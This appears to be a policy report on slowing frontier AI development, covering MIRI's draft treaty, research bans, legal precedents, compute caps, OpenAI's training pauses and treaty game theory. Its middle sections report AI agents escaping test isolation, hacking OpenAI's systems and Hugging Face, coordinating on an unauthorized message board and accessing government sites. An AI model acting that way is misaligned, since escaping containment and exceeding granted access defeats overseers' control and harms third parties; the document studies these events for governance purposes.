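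Another MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), suggests that a halt to chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades without limits on research. That would work only if the world does not yet have enough chips to train a dangerous model. That condition now looks doubtful, since about 0.2 percent of the world's AI chips can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

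### What MIRI's draft would forbid

The draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which its authors define as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. It restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the compute thresholds
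- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide

An international body would divide this research into controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. States would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, or supplying chips for it. These extra bans are meant for cases such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

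Research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities. People could keep using existing models. Developers could train new ones below 10^22 FLOP without approval, and up to 10^24 FLOP with it. Inspectors would check that the approved runs used only known methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

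Each country would set up an agency to tell researchers in neighbouring fields what the limits were and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. Article IX of another version of the text, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also monitor these researchers' "whereabouts". A scientist who accidentally discovered a forbidden method would report it through a secure channel.

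Few other proposals go this far. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and only two include monitoring researchers' employment. Aaron Scher of MIRI is the first author of both.

### How inspectors might find forbidden research

Scher's later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), lists 28 measures that could help enforce a research ban. In companies that inspectors already know about, AI software could screen code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors would not have to read trade secrets. Full-time auditors could work on site, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978. Employees from different divisions could also regularly sign statements that no forbidden work was under way. These statements would cost little, but would not stop someone determined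 to cheat.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Police could also run sting operations, offering researchers or chip owners a part in a fake illegal project.

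Reviewing the code for training runs on monitored chips would make secret research less useful. A group might develop a better method on a few hidden chips, but could not use it on a large monitored cluster without showing it to inspectors. Code review would not stop a government that also had a large hidden data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

He acknowledges that officials could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The risk is greatest with measures such as monitoring software on researchers' work computers, and much smaller with whistleblower protections.

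### Atomic secrets

The United States has restricted one field of science by law since 1946. The Atomic Energy Act covers information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons and about producing fissile material. Such information is "restricted data" from the moment someone creates it, without an official having to classify it, so lawyers call it "born secret". The Act applies to private citizens as well as government scientists. In 2001 the Department of Energy used it to classify a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed privately.

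The main court test of the "born secret" rule came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. A federal judge banned publication that March. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case and the magazine published the article, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

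The judge's order was a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. American courts almost never allow these. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect a ban on publishing AI research to face the standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, which allows a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government could point to Hiroshima when it argued about bombs. Mark and Scher wrote that AI had caused no comparable destruction, and that remains true despite more recent incidents. A court might still let the government suppress instructions for making a pathogen, but the government would have a harder time justifying a ban on publishing a faster training method, which does no damage until someone uses it to build a dangerous model.

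Congress could write a similar law for AI, and Mark and Scher think one is needed because no agency now has clear authority to classify private AI research. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. It could apply to a company's work on a defence contract, but not to research the company pays for itself. A 1985 presidential directive rules out security restrictions on publishing unclassified research, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2008, according to FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. A president could revoke that directive, but it has shaped what universities expect when they accept federal money.

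Nuclear research was also much easier to restrict by law than AI research is. In 1946 the government already controlled nearly all American work on the bomb, whereas private companies and universities around the world do most AI research.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor not to disclose an invention described in a patent application. Each order lasts a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. More than 5,000 orders are in force, many of them on inventions that the government paid for. An inventor who violates an order can go to prison for up to two years.

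These orders would do little to control AI research, because they affect only people who apply for patents. A company can keep a training method as a trade secret and use it freely, and an academic can publish a paper without applying for a patent. The orders have also provoked resistance. In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had one placed on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The government withdrew the order within months, after protests.

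### The fight over encryption

For most of the 1990s, American law treated encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, because putting the code online would make it available to foreigners. He sued the department in 1995.

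A district court ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The court then withdrew that decision so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the Constitution protects source code, but said judges must consider what the code can do.

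Mark and Scher conclude that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, because nobody reads those to learn an idea. A government would therefore find it easier to stop a company from releasing a model than to stop a researcher from publishing the method behind it. Program code falls between algorithms and weights. Courts have upheld bans on software that breaks the copy protection on DVDs because of what the software does.

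These cases are about communication, and a ban on running experiments might be easier to defend. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether scientists have a constitutional right to experiment, and governments already restrict experiments on people and pathogens. A law could forbid running certain training experiments on chips while leaving people free to discuss the theory. But ideas could still spread under such a law, which MIRI's draft tries to prevent by banning publication and teaching.

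The encryption controls worked for a time on companies that sold products openly. American firms gave foreign customers web browsers with keys so weak that a student broke one in three and a half hours in 1997. The controls were much worse at containing ideas. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

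The NSA is now trying to restrain AI research on the same subject. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials in 2026 that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. A private request avoids a court fight over free speech and can work quickly when only three companies need to agree, but the public cannot check whether they complied.

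Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that restricting the search for weaknesses would leave Americans more exposed to attack. Much the same objection applies to restricting AI safety research, which also involves looking for dangerous flaws.

### Separating safety research from capability research

Some of the most useful safety research has also made AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that they could train AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly to make it do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn language models that only continued text into helpful assistants, including ChatGPT. A regulator who approved the first experiments as safety research would have helped to create a very successful commercial product.

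Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. That is a cautious rule for a company dividing up its computing power, but a criminal ban based on it would cover a great deal of safety research. Safety researchers also need access to advanced models. *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, argues that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that argument, but some dangerous behaviour may well appear only in the most capable models.

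A vague ban could also fail in American courts, which can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. MIRI's draft restricts methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce computation, and researchers may not know whether a method will do either until they test it. A list of banned techniques would be clearer, but researchers could work on techniques not yet on it.

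Updating the list could take months. Mark and Scher describe a federal process with up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. If the process took 240 days, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by about half at the threefold yearly rate that MIRI's draft takes from a 2024 estimate. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, it would fall by about two-thirds. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps.

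### Researchers and what they already know

The number of people to monitor depends on whom the ban is meant to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups. The figures in the last column of the table apply if officials interview everyone in a group once a year and each interviewer sees 200 people.

| Group | Approximate number | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | A few |
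| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 25 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 350 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | 5,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 50,000 for every 10 million people |

A small office could monitor the first two groups, who probably know most of the newest methods. Frontier companies already guard these methods from competitors. Scher thinks outsiders might stay several months behind if the companies stopped publishing and leaking them. The need for large experiments also helps protect this lead, because many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale, and only someone with a lot of chips can find out which ones.

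However, methods are harder to protect than models. In a report on protecting model weights, RAND points out that a company can keep the weights in a few secure places, while knowledge of its methods is spread among many people. Someone can remember a useful trick and take it to another employer. Scher and colleagues suggest paying former AI researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. Paying AI researchers would cost far more, because their current salaries are so high.

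A ban on AI research could slow the discovery of new methods, but it could not take back those already published. The papers on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 describe their methods in detail, and people around the world have copies. Anyone with enough chips could still use published methods or combine them in new ways. A ban would therefore preserve more control the sooner governments adopted it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) recommends acting early partly because governments may not notice when they have lost the ability to restrain AI.

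### Experiments by AI agents

Monitoring people will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and development. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues had judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up such research substantially. They also warned that checking how people use an existing model is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

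An AI agent can write code, run an experiment and plan the next one, and its owner can copy it at almost no cost. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could produce about 32,000 tokens per second if they ran this model as efficiently as Meta's chips trained Llama. That would be enough for 640 agents writing 50 tokens per second each. The actual number would probably be lower, because models usually use chips less efficiently when generating text than during training, and the experiments would need chips too.

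Scher proposes software that would check what AI agents are working on, and chips that would run only approved models. Monitoring agents raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but these measures would work only on chips that inspectors had found. He also suggests limiting code to 5 percent of a new model's training data, to make the model worse at AI research. This limit would do nothing about existing capable models, especially any whose weights people can download.

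### How much a ban might slow progress

No one appears to have published an estimate of how much a research ban would slow progress. The closest is Scher's guess that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would withdraw. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

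Less effort does not necessarily mean proportionally less progress. At the threefold yearly rate in MIRI's draft, the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. If a ban reduced the speed of progress to a fraction s of its present level, the same tenfold fall would take

T = 2.1 / s years.

If progress were proportional to effort, cutting effort to 10 percent would stretch this to 21 years, and cutting it to 1 percent would stretch it to 210. But researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing most of them might slow progress less than that. If speed depended on the square root of effort, the same cuts would give only about 7 and 21 years. At the newer sixfold rate, all these times would be about 40 percent shorter. Nobody has measured how the speed of AI progress depends on effort. All these times could also be overestimates if people who ignored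 the ban replaced the missing researchers with AI agents.

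## Slowing development inside the companies

Frontier developers already know which chips are training which model, what their AI agents are working on and who started each job. Outside inspectors would struggle to get this information. In the second half of 2026, employees and executives of these companies, along with outside researchers, proposed using it to slow development from within. They called this pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it.

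### The letter and the Hugging Face incident

The term spread through *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of frontier developers signed in July. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and more people signed later. Pachocki, Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all signed it.

The open letter of 2023 had called for a pause. The signatories of this one instead asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, so that the option would exist if people needed it. They warned that once AI companies automated their own research, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. In a comment beside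 the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI went further and said no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. OpenAI stopped some of its training the following month.

OpenAI had a particular reason to do so. In July its AI agents had broken into parts of its own research systems and into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, which nobody had told them to attack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to investigate with a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board they had no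 permission to use.

The incident at OpenAI hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Anthropic's models had also escaped tests. After reviewing more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests, the company disclosed three cases in which a model had reached real computers outside the test, according to the newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had hacking abilities at the "critical" level of the company's own safety policy, and it paused some work on the model (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave Astra and the Hugging Face incident as the two reasons for slowing down. Accounts of this first pause differ. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) said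 the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, while Axios described a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. The delay was short, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent training on search tasks found a gap in the network controls around it and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. They ended the training run after two and a half hours, according to 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. The company then stopped training its newest models, testing them, and running them with access to tools. ChatGPT and the paid service for developers continued as normal.

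OpenAI disclosed around the same time that its agents had exceeded their instructions in other ways, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had more safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Work restarted on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The company abandoned the run that had caused the trouble and planned to start a new one with further measures to keep the model to its task. The old run had already penalised this kind of escape, but the penalty had evidently not been enough to prevent it.

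These pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop and restart training without serious harm to its business. If 290,000 H100s had stood idle for 11 days at $2 per hour each, the lost rent would have been about $153 million. OpenAI could probably have avoided much of that loss by using the chips to serve customers. Earlier in September, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

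OpenAI's pauses are much weaker evidence that companies would accept a long pause, or one that someone else controlled. OpenAI chose what to stop, set the condition for restarting and judged for itself when it had met it. Public information about the pauses comes mostly from the company's own statements.

### A faster way to stop

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself fails, the models stop too. Research teams do not have to build their own off switches, because the system works through the infrastructure that runs the models.

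The 35 seconds covers only the last step. In September, OpenAI took up to 18 minutes to notice the problem and assign someone to it, and most of the two and a half hours came after that. A faster switch will not help much if staff take two hours to decide whether to use it, so OpenAI has also arranged for some jobs to pause automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

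Reinforcement learning depends on the model constantly producing output, so the system can stop this training by stopping the output. Pretraining involves no such output, and OpenAI's description does not mention stopping it. Still, a company with such a system could, in less than a minute, carry out a government order to suspend a model's use or its reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before deciding whether to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities appear at each stage and are hard to predict. The procedure resembles the staged approval that a licensing agency might require,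 except that the developer approves its own run.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026 between OpenAI's two pauses, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

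He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it learning to make models safe. He argued that researchers would have had little use for the extra time in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that now worries people.

The essay set out three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever other companies did.

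In November he turned the plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises the main duties:

- A company would assess a frontier model's risks each time it began training the model or using it internally.
- Government testers or licensed private ones could block a release or a training run.
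- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- A model that passed set levels of capability could not go further without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the federal rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

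Anthropic has adopted some of this voluntarily. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and introduced a short waiting period. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, to improve the model's behaviour and protect its weights from theft. It has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so the company could reverse them.

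### Evaluators with a desk in the building

An embedded evaluator could check whether a company was keeping its promises, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. Amodei compares the job to that of a bank supervisor. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, attacks the comparison in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). A company can ask evaluators it has invited to leave, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to have supervisors, whose findings are backed by large fines.

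Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. If they earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, many will eventually apply for jobs there. He expects their relationship with the company to be more like Arthur Andersen's with Enron, the energy company whose misleading accounts the accounting firm approved before Enron collapsed in 2001.

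More broadly, he complains that Amodei's proposals all help Anthropic, since they would require competitors to do what Anthropic already does. He notes that Anthropic was then leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

Karpf wrote this before the November essay, which answers part of his objection by calling for testers with legal power to block a model. A levy on all frontier developers, paid through a government agency, could also address the problem of who pays. Until Congress passes such measures, however, the evaluators have only the authority the company gives them. They can still be useful, because a company that expelled them after an unfavourable report would attract attention.

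### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people taking part in the process or understanding it. He would still let companies use AI in their research, as they have for years, for example to write code that filters data. His proposed law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work.

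The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this laughably small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic could no longer control its AI after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

Even these figures are too high, as Häggström recognises, because they assume that no progress happens during the wait. The company can continue its research with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let it work s times as fast. In a wait of w days, the company does the work that would have taken w/s days with the new model, so it loses

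w × (1 − 1/s) days.

| Length of wait | Delay if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 5 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The delay is longest when each model greatly speeds up research, which is when Amodei thinks slowing down matters most. People who doubt that AI will speed up research have little reason to oppose the rule, since if they are right it would cause almost no delay. The delay could be shorter than the table suggests, because a company needs some of that time to test a new model anyway.

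The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had suggested a much stricter version in August. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* proposes making companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The public might then have a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, and a new model would have no chance to sabotage its successor until the wait ended. Auditors would have to judge which of a model's tasks counted as AI research, but the group thinks they could learn to do this.

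### Logging and capping compute

Two members of the same group, Dean and Larsen, published a more detailed plan in November. They note that a company can slow development only by using fewer resources, such as computing power or labour, or by using them less efficiently. They chose computing power because it can be counted. They also argue that other restrictions need the same records of computing power, since a company could otherwise break a rule on some of its chips and leave those chips out of its reports.

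First, the company would log every job on every chip. For an experiment, the log would record who started it, the code and data it used, the chip type and hours, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. For work a model did for a customer, the log would record whether the company later trained on the conversation. Staff would then convert the hours into H100-equivalents or a similar unit.

Next, software and human reviewers would sort the jobs by purpose, to separate capabilities work from everything else. The table shows how the company in Dean and Larsen's example might divide its compute before and after slowing down. The columns do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

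| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

When the count includes customers' conversations that the company uses for training, the capabilities share falls from 66 to 20 percent. The company would not have to switch anything off, and it could use the freed chips to earn more from customers if there was enough demand.

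Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish these shares every two weeks, after an outside auditor has checked them. Each report would include an estimate of its error, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would pick these projects at random, giving those that used more compute a greater chance of selection. At first the reports could be part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Dean and Larsen would later move them into financial disclosures, where executives could face serious penalties for lying.

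Capabilities work remains hard to define for regulation, because so much safety research also makes models more useful. To avoid this problem, the AI Futures Project's August paper proposes requiring companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research, and to publish the code and results of the safety research with few exceptions. A company could still disguise capabilities research as safety research, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the results for free. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models.

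### How much time a cap might buy

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. By this they mean a runaway acceleration in which AI systems build better ones. The estimate assumes that such an explosion is coming, that it depends heavily on computing power, and that companies obey the cap. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

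A simple calculation suggests why the delay is not longer. Reducing the capabilities share from 66 to 15 percent cuts the computing power for that work by a factor of 4.4. But the cap is a share of a growing total. If a company's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for worldwide sales of AI chips, the capabilities team would have as much as before after

ln(66/15) / ln(2.5) ≈ 1.6 years.

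Better methods would help development regain speed sooner. To maintain the slowdown, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap or also limit total compute.

The cap also has to work when companies misreport their compute use. Dean and Larsen think their basic audit is not reliable enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They believe auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company reporting 15 percent might be using 21 percent, or two-fifths more than the rule allows. That would still be less than a third of the 66 percent it used before. The 6 percent figure is an estimate for a system that nobody has yet tried on a real company.

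Dean and Larsen do not think a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use that year to prepare stronger, longer-lasting controls.

The August paper goes further and proposes that regulators limit risk directly, perhaps to a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month. Three companies at that limit would together reach a 40 percent chance in about 17 months, since 1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40. The group acknowledges that this risk is enormous by the standards of aviation, but thinks that even 1 percent a month might be hard to achieve. Compute shares are cruder, but they don't require anyone to estimate the chance of disaster. They are also harder for a hostile government to use against one company, because the same percentage applies to all.

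### Competition and antitrust law

Any company that slows down alone risks falling behind. Amodei observes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic's six-week delay could use up a large part of any lead. According to Häggström, Amodei will not adopt the longer waiting period without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop whatever its competitors do.

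OpenAI has made a similar case for common rules. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors. OpenAI later proposed common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that would bind several developers.

Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. In the United States, the likely obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering whether it did any good. A court might treat an agreement not to train better models the same way, because customers would get worse products than they would under competition.

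A safety motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agreed to slow development. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The society had argued that engineers who competed on price would design unsafe buildings, but the court said the Sherman Act does not allow the argument that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies could argue that they were setting a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently, but few executives would want to be the first to test that argument in court.

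The government could remove most of the antitrust risk. Companies that slow down because a law requires it have not conspired, and Congress could exempt a voluntary agreement. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow certain government-sponsored agreements for national defence. Officials used it in 2020 to let competing firms coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Anthropic's 14-day wait does not need this protection, because the company adopted it alone.

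### Companies outside the agreement

Parekh says that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported Amodei's September proposal within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the industry's chips, did not. A developer that stayed out of an agreement could buy those chips and catch up while the others waited, and it would have more to gain from staying out if they slowed down a lot.

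A law could bind every developer in the United States, but not those elsewhere. Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a year's delay could eliminate it if Chinese companies continued at full speed. The AI Futures Project expects them to slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American models and may steal American methods, and a delay would leave them less to copy. A company that relied mainly on its own research would slow down least.

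Amodei would regulate only companies at or near the frontier. This spares small firms the cost, but it also lets companies further behind keep developing at full speed. If the leaders were moving slowly, a follower with better methods might reach the frontier before evaluators arrived at its offices.

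## Whether rival states would accept and keep limits

Scher and colleagues estimate in MIRI's draft treaty that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, a company in some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Limits on training therefore depend on rival governments accepting them and keeping them while each suspects the other of cheating.

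### When a state gains by racing

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can model the problem simply. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to race towards more capable AI or restrain themselves. In the invented scores below, the first number in each pair is A's and the second is B's.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
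| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A does better by racing whatever state B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The choice changes if racing might ruin both states. Suppose that any race, whether one state runs it or both, has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that costs each side 100 points. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 5 − 100p, which is less than 3 when p is above 2 percent. At 3 percent, the scores are:

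| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A races | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Now each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, but still prefers to race if it expects the other to race. Either outcome can last, and which one the states reach depends on whether they trust each other. If a second racer doubled the risk to 6 percent, joining a race would be worth −5, and a state would do better to stay out whatever its rival did.

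Much of the disagreement about treaties is about the size of p. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. A government that accepted that estimate would want mutual restraint, but one that thought the danger negligible would be in the situation shown in the first table and would need some other reason to keep its word.

Detection can provide one. Suppose that A signs an agreement under the first table and then cheats in secret. With probability q, B finds out in time to restart its own programme, and A gets 1 point instead of 5. Cheating is then worth

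5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q,

which is less than 3 if q is above one half. If a cheat who is caught also loses 6 points through sanctions, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough. Inspections do not have to be perfect, but they do have to be fast. A state with 290,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten days.

An honest state worries instead about how badly it would do if its rival cheated undetected. Suppose that outcome is worth −10 instead of 0 to state A, whose rival is B. If detection works half the time, signing is better for A than an open race only if A thinks the chance that B will cheat is below about 27 percent. If detection works nine times in ten, that threshold rises to about 65 percent. Better inspections therefore make states more willing to sign as well as less willing to cheat.

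### Costly promises and a popular technology

Koonin expects states to break any agreement that limits AI development, and compares such an agreement with the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements. Governments signed them, then withdrew, revised their targets or let emissions rise. The cost of cutting emissions is immediate and falls on identifiable groups, while the benefits are distant and shared with countries that do nothing. Limits on AI would also weaken a state militarily, in areas such as intelligence, cyber operations and logistics.

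He adds that the temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more decisive in war. In the first table, when the prize for racing alone rises from 5 points to 11, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 50 to 80 percent. An inspection system that was good enough when the states signed could therefore become inadequate, even if it still detected cheating just as reliably.

Nuclear arms control is a partial counterexample, because it limited weapons of great military importance. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. But both sides kept thousands more, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance. A few hidden data centres might matter much more if they produced a far more capable model.

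Koonin also thinks agreements would restrain only honest states, because an authoritarian state could hide violations that outsiders would see in a democracy. This objection depends on his view that nobody can verify AI development. Sensors and inspectors in the United States and China would reduce the difference, though journalists, courts and whistleblowers would probably still expose an American violation sooner than a Chinese one.

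Koonin's other political argument is that AI is too useful to restrain for long. Most countries gave up little that their citizens would notice when they decided not to build nuclear weapons. Giving up better AI would mean slower progress in cancer diagnosis, drug development, farming and weather forecasting. Koonin acknowledges that many Americans are hostile to AI, but says they object to uses such as hiring or policing, not to their country leading its development.

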